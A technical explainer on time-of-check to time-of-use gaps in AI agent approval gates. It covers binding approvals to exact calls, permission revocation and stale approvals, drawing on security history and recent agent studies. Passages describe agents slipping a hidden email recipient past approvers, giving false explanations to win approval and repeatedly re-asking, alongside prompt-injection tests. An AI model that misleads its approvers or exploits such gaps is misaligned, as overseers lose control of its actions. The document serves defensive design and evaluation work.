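# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps between an agent gate's approval and the executed action

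## What a gate checks and why its answer can expire

A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when software checks whether an action is permissible and then performs it in a later step, assuming that nothing relevant has changed. Operating-system researchers described the flaw in the 1970s. It has reappeared in systems built around AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as paying an invoice or deleting a file, and other software carries them out. Many of these systems have a checkpoint, or gate, that approves or refuses the agent's actions before they are carried out. Even if every decision is correct when the gate makes it, the system may still do things the gate would refuse, because conditions can change between approval and execution.

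### From proposal to effect

An agent acts by producing a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and supplies its arguments. A gate is software outside the model that allows or blocks the proposed action before it takes effect. A gate that fails closed also blocks the action when it cannot establish that the action is allowed. An approval is the gate's recorded decision to allow an action, whether a rule, a program or a person made it. The effect is the change the action makes in the world, such as a transfer, a new agent or a deleted file. The sink is the last component between the gate and the effect that can still block the action, and is often a payment service or a database. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "commit boundary" for the last point at which the system can withhold an effect.

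*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes one such gate and traces a request to send an email through it. The gate first rewrites the request in a standard form, so that requests that differ only in field order become identical. It then computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if the request changes. Next, it evaluates the request against a numbered version of the policy and a fingerprint of the current state. In the trace, the gate defers the decision to a human reviewer and logs that outcome. The component that would send the email accepts only a signed token issued for the request's hash.

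Fatmi then submits the same email, with the same recipient and text, under a tighter policy and again under a changed state. The gate denies it both times. An approval therefore applies to an action under a particular policy and state, and it can become invalid even if the action doesn't change.

### The file name that came to mean another file

The textbook case comes from Unix, where some programs run with the full powers of the system administrator even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program has to save data to a file that the user names. It should write to the file only if the user could have done so without the program, so it first calls the function `access` to check whether the user has permission. If so, it calls `open` and writes the data.

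`access` and `open` both take the file's name. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a case in which that name refers to a harmless temporary file when `access` runs, but to the system's password file by the time `open` runs. The test gives the right answer about the first file, but the program writes to the second, which it never tested. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw. In 1994, a contributor to the Bugtraq security mailing list who signed as James wrote that `access` returns what was true, which may no longer be true.

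Bishop and Dilger trace the fault to how the program refers to the file. A path name is an indirect reference, which the system resolves again at each use through directories that other people may be able to change. A file descriptor, the number a program receives when it opens a file, refers to the file itself, and no other process can redirect it. Two calls that use the same descriptor therefore reach the same file, though its contents can still change between them.

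They also identify two conditions that must both hold before anyone can exploit the flaw. There must be an interval between the check and the action that relies on it, and someone untrusted must be able to invalidate the check's result during that interval. If the file sits in a directory that no outsider can alter, the interval is harmless. Agent gates seldom have this protection, because they check balances, tickets and permissions that other people and programs change throughout the day.

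The idea was already two decades old when Bishop and Dilger took it up. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) used "time-of-check to time-of-use" as an existing term, and its example is closer to an agent gate than the Unix one is. A user's program requests a transfer of data into memory. The operating system validates the request, including the memory address, and queues it until the device is free. If the address changes while the request waits, the operating system acts on an address it never validated. Abbott and colleagues called the interval between validation and use a "timing window". An approved tool call that waits for a busy payment service is exposed to the same risk.

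Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, named the general principle complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They advised skepticism toward proposals to gain speed by storing the result of one check and reusing it, and required the system to update remembered results systematically when authority changes. An agent gate's approval is a remembered result of this kind. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that withdrawing authority from someone in the middle of a task is awkward, because letting the person finish leaves sensitive material exposed, while cutting the person off at once may wreck the work in progress.

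### The timeline and the safety condition

Here *a* is the action as the gate examined it, and *s* is the state the gate consulted, meaning the permissions, facts and balances its answer depends on. When the effect commits (becomes durable), the action is *a′* and the state is *s′*, either of which may differ from what the gate checked.

```
proposal       check         approval                   commit
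   |             |              |                          |
   +-------------+--------------+--------------------------+---> time
              reads a, s    records "allow"        a' happens in s'
                 |<-------- check-to-use gap ------------->|
```

The gate establishes allowed(*a*, *s*), meaning that the rules permit the action *a* it checked in the state *s* at the time of the check. Safety requires allowed(*a′*, *s′*), where *a′* is the exact action that takes effect and *s′* is the state at that moment. A time-of-check to time-of-use failure occurs when the first condition holds and the second does not.

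Santos-Grueiro calls a fuller version of this requirement commit-time authorization. When an effect commits, it must have at least one complete justification, which consists of a live grant (a permission that someone with authority has issued and can withdraw), current facts, finished prerequisites, a match between the request and what the grant covers, and an execution path that nobody has cancelled. These parts must all belong to the same justification, so a system may not combine the live grant from one approval with the current facts from another. If one approval has gone stale but a second, valid one covers the same effect, the effect may still proceed.

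*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) draws a related condition from database theory. Any parallel run must have the same policy meaning as some sequential run in which the state immediately before each effect authorizes that effect. A design can still check early if it keeps the relevant part of the state unchanged until the effect happens.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate web browsers, proposes a second check immediately before each action. Software compares the live page with the page on which the agent based its plan, and pauses if something relevant has changed. This shortens the gap considerably, but a short one remains between the second check and the click. To remove it, the sink has to check and act in one atomic step, with no state in between that others can see or use.

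The sink also needs something to compare with the current case, and a record that someone pressed "approve" is not enough. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls the gap structural because approval, change and execution happen at different times. It points out that a layer that evaluates an action only at the moment of approval does not keep the facts, policy and authority behind its decision, so it cannot check later whether the case is still the one it approved.

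Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories, all since fixed, for failures of this kind in three deployed agent products. Five were errors of timing, in which an approval remained in effect after the facts it depended on had changed, for example because a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened. The other twelve were errors of scope, in which nothing had changed in the interval but the approval had never covered what the agent executed. Advisories record only what people find and report, so these proportions are a poor guide to how common each kind is. A sink that tests allowed(*a′*, *s′*) refuses both kinds.

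An effect can also occur before the check. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose versions before 1.0.111 could execute code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. As with an expired approval, no valid permission existed at the moment of the effect.

### Four ways for one approval to go wrong

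Take a parent agent that may spend $100 a day and keep at most three sub-agents, which are agents that it creates and equips with part of its own permissions or budget. Early one morning it has spent nothing and has two sub-agents running. It proposes to create one more and fund it with $60. The gate checks both limits, finds room under each and approves. That answer is correct, and it can still go wrong in four ways:

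- The action changes: the amount in the request becomes $90 after the check, and the new sub-agent receives $90 on an approval for $60.
- The permission or a fact behind it changes: the parent's owner withdraws its right to create sub-agents while the request sits in a queue, and the sub-agent starts anyway.
- The quantity left changes: another worker acting for the same parent spends $50 after the check, and the $60 takes the day's total to $110.
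- The approval serves twice: the confirmation gets lost on the network, the parent repeats its request, and one approval produces two new sub-agents with $60 each.

A shrinking budget is one of the facts behind an approval, but it needs separate treatment because the gate's own approvals change it, whereas permissions usually change because somebody decides to change them. Every approved purchase makes some other check a little more out of date. In Peng's smallest example, a team has used nine of its ten credits, and two one-credit transfers are each acceptable on their own but together bring the total to eleven. The remedy also differs, because a system can set aside $60 for a pending action but can't set aside an owner's continued consent.

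Reusing an approval can cause harm even when every other condition holds. Suppose the parent's limits are $500 and ten sub-agents, and it uses one approval to create two sub-agents. The second creation could stay within both limits and match the approved action, with the grant still live and the money available, but the owner would have one more sub-agent than anyone agreed to. The safety condition therefore also needs a rule that a one-time approval authorizes at most one effect. A system can enforce this rule by making used approvals part of the state. *AID-Guard* (2026), an authorization design for agents that act on delegated permissions, does this in its strictest mode, where a single transaction performs the effect and uses up the permission, so a repeated request gets back the stored result of the first.

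### Delay and parallel work are enough

Much of the older literature concerns attackers, because a file name rarely comes to point to the password file by accident. In shared services, these races can happen without an attacker. On 19 October 2025, Amazon's DynamoDB database service began to fail across the company's Northern Virginia region. The disruption ended the following afternoon, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ (2025) quotes the company's finding that the root cause was a "latent race condition" in the system that manages the service's network addresses.

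The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* describes two automated workers that were applying address plans. One ran slowly and was still applying an old plan when the other finished applying the newest one and began deleting older ones. By then, the slow worker's check on its own plan was stale. The clean-up deleted the old plan while it was in use, which removed every address for the service in that region. Both workers were following their instructions, and no intruder was involved.

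Research on agents takes the same broad view. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of the flaw in agents built on language models. It covers any change to the environment between two dependent steps, whether an adversary or some other process makes it. Santos-Grueiro likewise requires enforcement to cover harmless concurrency as well as attacks.

### Why agents widen the gap

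For some thirty years, specialists rated the file-system flaw a low risk because an attack succeeded only if the steps of two programs interleaved in the right order by chance. Against the text editor vi, the success rate was a few percent for files under a megabyte. In 2006, Wei and Pu showed in *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat* that an attack depends much less on luck on machines with several processors, because both programs can run at once. The old risk estimate no longer applied because the hardware had changed, even though the flaw in the code was the same.

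An agent's model can lengthen the interval between check and use. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.7 seconds between a call that read some state and a later call that relied on it, for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o in a simulated Slack workspace. When they fused the two calls into a single tool, so that the model did no reasoning in between, the gap fell to 0.07 seconds. Nearly all of the gap was therefore the time the model took to read one result and compose the next call. Fatmi's gate reaches a decision in about two milliseconds at the median, so a faster gate would hardly help. Models that reason at length before each call probably leave a longer gap than GPT-4o did.

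Human review makes the interval much longer, because agents make proposals at machine speed and people answer when they have time. Peng uses the term "stale approval" for a person's decision that no longer authorizes the effect because other operations used up the budget or stock it relied on while the request was waiting.

Long jobs also require a decision about when to check authority. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers workflows that several agents carry out over a long period, during which someone may lose a role or an administrator may reclassify a document. The system can check authority when the workflow starts, at each access to data, or before it hands over the results. Checking at each access is correct, but it may stop a workflow halfway and leave work to undo. The paper treats the choice as a matter of governance as much as engineering, which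 seems right, since somebody has to decide whether a half-finished job is worse than an unauthorized one.

Parallel work increases the number of changes that can occur between a check and the action it approves. Suppose twenty workers share a budget and each completes a purchase every ten seconds. During a two-second gap between one worker's check and its purchase, the others complete about four purchases. If the request waits an hour for a person to approve it, they complete nearly seven thousand.

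## Actions that change between approval and execution

One of the four ways an approval can go wrong is that the action changes before it is executed. For example, the owner approves $60 for a sub-agent, but the payment service pays $90. A binding prevents this by tying the approval to one exact action.

### How the executed call comes to differ

An approved call seldom goes straight to the tool that executes it. The agent runtime, the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls, usually saves the unfinished run while it waits for a person's decision. A different process may load that run hours later. If other software can write to the saved arguments, it can change one, such as a payment amount, while the call is still marked "approved".

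What a name refers to can also change after approval. For example, the stored request may be to "fund the research account", and the payment tool may look up that name in an address book only when it pays. If someone changes the entry after approval, the money goes to a different account even though the text of the request is the same.

Some systems rebuild the approved request instead of keeping it, for example by reloading a workflow file, reading the arguments back out of the conversation or fetching a record from a database. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Approval to Execution* that a rebuilt request can keep the approval's identifier, the tool's name and the expected format but have a different target.

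An approval may also cover only part of the request. If it names only a run, a session or a tool, any of the arguments can change after approval. When Zhu and colleagues tied approvals to only the action's target in one released package, altered content got through in all five runs. Tying approvals to the complete arguments blocked the altered content in all five.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites reports of released products that executed something other than what the user had approved. Most of the fixed advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected concern approvals that never covered the executed action.

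### The same mistake in system-call wrappers

Operating systems once had a gate closely resembling an agent gate. A program gets services from the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making system calls, for example to open a file. Security developers wrapped these calls in code that examined the arguments first and could refuse the call.

The wrapper and the kernel used the same copy of a short argument, such as a number. A longer argument, such as a file path or a network address, stayed in the program's memory, and the call carried only a pointer to it. The wrapper copied the argument and checked it. The kernel then copied it again from the program's memory and used the second copy, which could differ from the first if another thread of the program had changed the memory in between.

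Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) showed that this arrangement failed widely. Sixteen of the 23 wrappers that came with one toolkit had at least one such flaw. The sound ones included wrappers that relied only on the call's number or on the kernel's own record of who was running the program. Wrappers that kept logs had an equivalent fault, so the audit trail could show a different command from the one that ran.

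Watson's attacks succeeded every time on two systems, and the shorter gap in one gave no protection. In that system, the gap between the two copies lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about two to five microseconds on Watson's machine. In the other, which relied on a separate process for its decision, the gap exceeded 100,000 cycles.

Some developers kept the wrappers and tried to protect the memory by making it read-only during a call. That disrupted legitimate multithreaded programs, and the implementation Watson examined also had holes. Structural changes were sounder. A system can pass all the arguments to the kernel in a single message, so that the wrapper and the kernel use the same values, or the kernel can make the check itself while it holds a lock on the object. In the blog post *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Light Blue Touchpaper,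 2007), Watson advised avoiding wrappers unless one is willing to rewrite the operating system around messages.

The lesson for an agent gate is to copy the request once, then check and use that copy. Watson also noted that a single copy prevents changes to the literal values but not to what they refer to. For example, a path can later lead to a different file. Binding in agent gates has to deal with both problems.

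### Binding an approval to one call

Suppose the parent agent asks to create a sub-agent that can read web pages and to put $60 in its account. The request gives the account by an alias, "research", and Ana, the parent's owner, has to approve it. The gate's record of the call might look like this:

```
tool          create_sub_agent
requested by  parent-agent (owner: Ana)
account       acct-4471, given as "research"
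amount        60.00 USD
permissions   read_web
```

Binding then takes five steps:

1. The gate puts the full call in canonical form, which gives every request a single spelling. Fields have a fixed order, "$60" and "60.0" both become 60.00 USD, and the gate refuses any argument that the tool's definition does not list.
2. It computes the digest of that form, a hash like the one in Fatmi's gate, which here covers the amount, the account and the permissions.
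3. Software that the agent cannot alter generates Ana's view from the canonical form. If the agent's own explanation appears, it sits in a separate box with a label that marks it as untrusted.
4. When Ana approves, the gate records the digest with an expiry time and a one-time number, or nonce, which distinguishes this approval from any other approval of an identical request.
5. At execution, the gate either runs the copy it stored or passes the request to a sink that computes the digest afresh and refuses if it differs from the approved one.

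In the notation of the safety condition, let *C* be the function that produces the canonical form and *H* the function that computes the digest. Ana's approval records *h* = *H*(*C*(*a*)), and the sink accepts *a′* only if *H*(*C*(*a′*)) = *h*. If nobody can find two canonical forms with the same digest, an accepted *a′* is the action Ana approved. The test does not check the state *s′*, so her permission or balance may still have changed.

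If something changes the amount to $90 after approval, the version of the fifth step in which the gate runs its stored copy still pays $60, because the gate never reads the altered request. In the other version, the sink compares digests and pays nothing. Running the stored copy is simpler, but the gate then needs the credentials to carry out the action. Comparing digests leaves the credentials with the sink, but the sink must apply exactly the same canonical rules as the gate.

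Neither version helps if the digest is stored beside the arguments where the same software can edit both, because whoever changes the amount can also replace the digest. The approval record needs a store that the agent cannot write to or a signature that the agent cannot produce. Agent Step-Up, a gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, has both. It runs on a separate machine, and a passkey on the user's phone signs the digest together with the nonce and the approval's identifier. The passkey is a signing key that never leaves the phone, and the agent receives only the identifier. On a laptop, the gateway took a median of only 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the signature, excluding network delays and the time a person takes to decide.

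The gate has to look up the alias "research" before it asks for approval and put the account number in the canonical form. If the form contained only the alias, an edit to the address book would redirect the money without changing the digest. Ana's view should show both the alias and the account number, because she recognizes the alias and the payment depends on the number.

Tools increasingly accept requests that describe a record instead of giving its exact identifier. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, recommend that business tools accept descriptions such as "the morning shift manager" and find the matching record themselves, because a model that must supply an exact identifier may invent one. Their procedure chooses the record before previewing the action, and their approval step saves a snapshot of the parameters. This is safe only if the snapshot contains the person's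 identifier, because someone else may be the morning shift manager by the time the action runs.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

European payment law requires payment providers to tie a payer's authentication of a remote electronic payment to the details of that payment. This rule is called "dynamic linking" in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 regulation. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. The provider may accept the code only for that amount and payee, and any change to either invalidates it. The regulation's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), leaves the technology open, so a provider may use one-time passwords, digital signatures or another cryptographic method.

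The alias problem also arose here, because a payee may have an account number, a phone number and a name, and some code-generating devices accept only digits. The European Banking Authority (EBA) replied that the regulation does not prescribe how to identify the payee. The code may incorporate part of the account number or none of it, as long as changing the payee still invalidates the code. The law therefore requires a changed payment to fail, and the provider can choose how to ensure that.

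The amount and payee are enough for an ordinary transfer, but an agent's request usually has more fields. Dynamic linking would protect Ana's $60 and the account that receives it, but the new sub-agent's permissions could still change, much as a payment signature can omit the purchased item. Kodathala and colleagues measured a related risk of showing an approver only the amount and payee, even though their gateway still bound every argument. When a simulated approver read only the prominent fields, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when it saw the full call. The missing fields included an email's text and additional recipients.

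The European Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December 2026 on replacing the directive behind these rules. Most provisions of the new package would not apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

### What Agent Step-Up measured

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues reported an audit of ten agent runtimes. They ran nine with a stub in place of the model and judged the tenth from its code. In eight, they could measure the binding between the approval and the executed action. It held in three and failed in four. In the eighth, a mismatched confirmation could not change the action, but anyone able to write to the session store could.

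In all four failures, the arguments could change after approval. Either the runtime executed whatever arguments it found when the run resumed, in its saved state or in a message history supplied by the caller, or it let later code edit arguments that earlier code had approved. One runtime that passed ties each call's identifier to a single canonical payload and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. These results describe default behavior. A team can close several of the gaps by resuming runs only from a trusted service and storing approvals carefully.

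The researchers also modeled their own gateway in Tamarin, a program that proves or refutes properties of security protocols. In the model, the agent is an adversary that chooses every call and sees everything the gateway returns. Tamarin proved that an action runs under an approval only if the user approved that action, that each approval permits at most one execution, and that an outsider with the user's public key can verify what the user's device signed. All 53 statements they tested came out as expected, including some they expected to be false, which described weaker designs or removed an assumption.

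The proof that the user approved the executed action assumes that the user decides from the trusted fields and disregards the agent's explanation, that only the holder of the device can register the first passkey, and that the web page requesting the signature shows the call being approved. The third assumption is necessary because a phone signs the digest without displaying what it represents. Dropping any one of the three assumptions allowed Tamarin to find an attack. The model omits expiry times and nonces and relies on fresh approval identifiers instead.

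Correctly binding an approval to a call is of little use if the approver agrees to the wrong call. To test how often this happens, the researchers had 15 language models from nine vendors act as approvers, a job some deployed agents already give to models. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, once from the agent's description alone and again from the view generated from the call. The models caught 30% of the attacks from the description and 98% from the generated view. The worst model's rate rose from 13% to 90%.

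In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused it when the view listed both recipients. No approver could have caught the copy from the description, so the 30% mostly measures how much information the description contained. This strengthens the case for a generated view, because a more capable approver would not have helped.

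The better view also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, though they had refused none when working from the descriptions. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had used placeholders instead of email texts and file contents, and the models complained about these placeholders in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2%.

Confirming on a second device had no measurable benefit. Confirming on the agent's own machine, with the same generated view, gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver, and the other three differed because the approvals on offer differed. However, no experiment tested a compromised display on that machine, which is when a second device, such as a phone, would help most. With limits on the number of requests, repeated asking still succeeded against a simulated person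 between 45% and 60% of the time, down from 100%. Approval did not protect against actions that the policy allowed without it.

The agent's explanation can undo the benefit of the generated view. The researchers replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which hidden instructions try to divert an agent, and had the agent give false explanations of its actions. With a simulated approver that always relies on the agent's explanation when it is shown, 54% of attacks succeeded when the explanation accompanied the generated view, the same rate as with the explanation alone. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 5%. The language models were less susceptible, and removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of them. The study had no human participants, so it is unknown whether people would respond more like the simulated approver or the language models.

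### Repairing systems that rebuild the action

A new system can store the approved call and execute it. An existing system may rebuild the call several times before it reaches the sink, so its developers need to know where to put the protection. Zhu and colleagues offer them a method for predicting whether a proposed repair will work.

One way to analyze gaps between approval and execution starts with the set of actions that an approval permits, and requires every action executed under that approval to belong to the set. The analysis then follows the action through each step that reloads, converts or looks up part of it. If a step takes a relevant value from a source that an attacker could change, the system must protect that value. It can either use an immutable snapshot of what it checked and never return to the original source, or check the complete final action and execute it in one atomic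 step.

When a workflow resumes after waiting for approval, the system might reload the workflow file and follow a reference in it to a record that supplies the target, content and operation. Freezing only the file at approval doesn't close the gap, because the record can still change afterward, even if the developer checked every field when the owner approved. Freezing the record as well would work, and so would an atomic check at the end.

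The researchers tested seven repairs on models of four approval paths, and all 28 predictions they recorded beforehand were right. An atomic check of the final action stopped every substitution on all four paths, but the same check with a gap before execution let a substitution through on each. Freezing only the first input worked on the two paths that read nothing changeable afterward and failed on the other two. The researchers then installed five repairs in released software and tried 60 out-of-scope actions. The repairs prevented all 60, with the software refusing to act in 55 cases and running the original action from its snapshot in the other five, and correctly approved actions still worked.

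The 28 cases are combinations of four paths that the researchers wrote themselves, so they show how the repairs work but give little evidence of how often real systems need them. The method also depends on an accurate description of the path. Two code-analysis tools recovered about three-quarters of the steps but fewer than half of the facts about individual fields, and human reviewers took a median of 63 minutes per case. When the researchers introduced six errors into the descriptions one at a time, three made an unsafe repair look safe.

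### Calls that look different and mean the same

Two requests with the same meaning get different digests if their canonical forms differ. A language model that repeats a request may write "60" where it wrote "$60.00" before, or list the fields in another order. If the canonical rules don't normalize such a variation, the sink refuses a payment that the owner approved. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in one toolkit, where three of five sample decimal numbers would have produced a different digest in a verifier written in another programming language. Such an error fails closed, and the payment needs a second approval.

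Rules that treat too many actions as the same are more dangerous, because one approval then fits two different actions. In a package that Zhu and colleagues tested, a complete fingerprint distinguished all 15 altered actions from the approved ones. A coarser fingerprint failed to distinguish them in all ten cases where the change was in a part it omitted. The approver's view needs to be as precise as the fingerprint. Agent Step-Up displays each value with its type, so that the word "true" and the logical value true look different.

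If the gate executes its stored copy of the request, the agent does not have to write the request again, which avoids many of these difficulties. They return wherever a separate sink makes the comparison, and the gate and the sink must then use the same version of the rules.

### Effects that the arguments do not mention

Binding covers only what the request contains. If the platform charges a $10 setup fee whenever a sub-agent starts, Ana's budget falls by $70 after she approved $60, even though every digest matches. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that approves changing an invoice's status to "paid". A database trigger, which is a rule that runs automatically when data changes, then adds a notification that nobody approved, and the call reports success.

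EffectMatch ties approval to the changes a call makes. Before execution, the application lists the changes it will accept. EffectMatch confirms that it can observe or block every way the call could make a lasting change, then runs the call inside an open database transaction so that nothing is permanent yet. It records every write, including those made by triggers, and compares the writes with the list. If they match and it can confirm that it observed every change, it commits the transaction. Otherwise, it undoes the changes and stops the steps that depend on them.

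In tests on three database tasks, triggers added a write, removed a row or altered a value without changing the submitted command. A conventional rule that inspected the command allowed all 27 faulty runs. EffectMatch stopped all 27 and committed all nine correct runs.

Checking outcomes can also prevent needless refusals. One test repeated a write in 36 runs across 12 business tasks, and in 27 of those runs the final state was still the approved one. EffectMatch committed those 27 and rejected the other nine. A workflow that undid its changes whenever a tool reported an error accepted the nine bad results and blocked 12 good ones. EffectMatch did equally well on a larger set of 206 tasks, but there the list of acceptable changes came from saved correct runs. For a new task, an application has to work out that list in advance, which is probably the most laborious part of the design.

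The method is strongest where software can inspect a change before it becomes permanent. EffectMatch's database version locks the relevant tables from its first read until it commits or rolls back, so other tasks that need those tables may have to wait. An outside payment service usually doesn't let software inspect a payment before it becomes final. In that case, EffectMatch can restrict the request, check the result afterward and hold back the steps that depend on it, but it cannot recall the money.

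### Approvals meant to be broad

Owners sometimes want to approve a range of calls rather than one exact call. Ana may be willing to let the parent agent fund any research sub-agent with up to $60, three times this week. The approval then has to bind those limits, and the sink checks that the call falls within them. Zhu and colleagues' definition lets an approval permit a set of actions as long as the set has explicit bounds. One released agent, whose approvals covered a whole directory, allowed changes of file and content within that directory, as it should, and refused every change of operation.

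European rules on batch payments set a precedent. According to the EBA, when a customer authorizes many payments together, the authentication code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, so the single approval doesn't cover any other recipients.

Agent Step-Up follows a similar principle when a user ticks "allow similar". The gateway itself writes the broader approval from the call the user has just seen, and the phone signs it. The amount may vary up to a cap, and free text may vary up to a maximum length. Every other argument, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses, keeps its approved value. The approval also has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a limit on the total. Ana could use it to let the agent top up one research account several times, but a payment to a different account would need her approval again.

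Whether such a broad approval makes the owner safer depends on how carefully the owner reads it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that had permission to send status emails and tried to reach a new recipient. When the approver read the prominent fields but sometimes missed a change, the broad approval reduced the agent's success rate from 20% to zero, because the recipient was fixed and there was nothing to overlook. When the approver was careless, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because a single approval also covered later uses.

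## Permissions and facts that change before the action commits

Binding ensures that the payment for Ana's new sub-agent is the $60 she approved, but not that the payment is still allowed. While the request waits, Ana can withdraw the parent agent's right to create sub-agents, her company can tighten its spending policy, or the finance department can block a vendor. Someone can also replace a file or web page the approval relied on. The request itself hasn't changed, so its digest still matches, even though the gate would now refuse it.

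### Old permissions that keep working

Revoking a permission changes one record, but software that works from a copy of that record may still apply the old permission. The most common copy is the access token, a signed statement of what its holder may do. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that when a service receives a self-contained token from Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system, it verifies the signature and reads the permissions and expiry time from the token without checking Entra ID for changes.

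The token's lifetime then determines how long a revoked permission keeps working. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, a guide for its Azure DevOps service, says that tokens usually last one hour and that the service may take that long to detect a deleted account. To shorten this delay, Entra ID can notify services of such events. Microsoft's general guide, also titled *Continuous access evaluation*, describes a response in near real time, with delays of up to 15 minutes while the notice spreads. Because services now rely mainly on these notices, the tokens can last up to 28 hours instead of the normal 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). If a notice is lost, the longer lifetime lets a revoked permission keep working for longer.

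A delay in revoking permission that is tolerable for a person can be too long for an agent, which can act many times before the revocation takes effect. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) treats a token as a cached permission and multiplies its lifetime by the agent's speed to calculate how many actions the agent can take after revocation. With a 60-second token, an agent making one request per second can take 60 actions, and one making 100 requests per second can take 6,000. In a simulation where a revocation notice was sent immediately, the agent could still take 500 actions because the notice took five seconds to arrive. A credential that expired after 50 uses allowed at most 50 actions, however fast the agent worked.

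A limit on uses, by contrast, is weak when an agent acts rarely. An agent that acts once a day could keep using a revoked 50-use credential for seven weeks, so a credential needs a time limit as well. For payments, 50 uses is far too many, and a sensible limit is often one.

Neither limit can undo an effect that has already happened. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that what revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed. If the agent has passed permissions on to sub-agents, revocation must reach them too. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses this problem.

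### The "new enemy" problem

A gate that looks up the permission every time can still get an old answer if it reads from a replica, a copy of the database that may lag behind the original. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) describe how Google handles this in Zanzibar, which stores permissions for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other services and keeps replicas in more than 30 locations.

The "new enemy" problem arises when a system checks access against outdated permissions or ignores the order of permission changes. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks Charlie to add new material to it. If the system checks Bob against a replica that doesn't yet reflect the removal, he can read what Charlie added. Similarly, if Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves documents into it, a system that registers the move but not the removal shows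 Bob the documents.

Reading the newest permissions for every check would prevent this, but many checks would then have to wait for a distant data center. Zanzibar instead uses consistency tokens, called zookies:

1. When Charlie saves the new material, the application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar checks its latest data and returns a token that encodes the time of that data.
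2. The application stores the token and the new material together in one atomic write.
3. When Bob opens the document, the application sends the token with its permission check. Zanzibar may use any replica at least as recent as the token, which therefore includes Bob's removal.

This works because the underlying database assigns timestamps that respect cause and effect, so Alice's change always has an earlier timestamp than Charlie's. It also adds little overhead, because replicas can usually answer locally when a token is more than ten seconds old. Pang and colleagues counted about a hundred checks with these older tokens for each one with a newer token.

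The token guarantees permissions at least as recent as the content, but not necessarily the latest ones. If nobody edits the document after Bob's removal, a lagging replica may briefly let him read the old version. That does limited harm, since he could have read it before. A payment after revocation is worse because it is a new effect. Zanzibar also returns a token for each permission change, and any check that carries this token will reflect the change. But the gate would first have to receive the token, which is hardly easier than being notified of the revocation.

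The check on Charlie's edit uses the latest data, but it can run in a separate transaction from the edit. Alice could therefore remove Charlie after the check and before the application saves the material.

### How likely a change is during the gap

A simple model shows how much the length of the gap matters. Suppose changes relevant to an approval arrive independently at an average rate *r*, and the gap lasts for a time *d*. The expected number of changes in the gap is *rd*. If arrivals follow a Poisson process, the standard model for independent events at a constant rate, the chance of no change is e^(−*rd*). The chance of at least one is therefore

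P = 1 − e^(−*rd*)

With an average of one relevant change per hour, the formula gives these values:

| Length of gap | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 1.7 seconds | 1 in 2,100 |
| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 1 hour | 63% |

For short gaps, the chance is almost exactly *rd*, so halving the gap halves the risk. The overall risk also grows with the number of actions. An agent that performs 1,000 actions a day would encounter a change about every other day with a 1.7-second gap, but only about once every five years with a two-millisecond gap.

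The model assumes that the timing of changes is unrelated to the action. That assumption fails if Ana approves a request, realizes her mistake and revokes the approval a minute later, because such revocations are especially likely to fall within the gap. It also fails if an attacker chooses when a change happens. The formula is useful for estimating the risk from ordinary background activity, but a design can still be unsafe when the result is small.

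### Tests of agents

Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo's tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. They removed tasks with only one tool call, which left 66. In 56 of these, the reference solution contained a call that relied on information read by an earlier call, and that information could change between the two calls.

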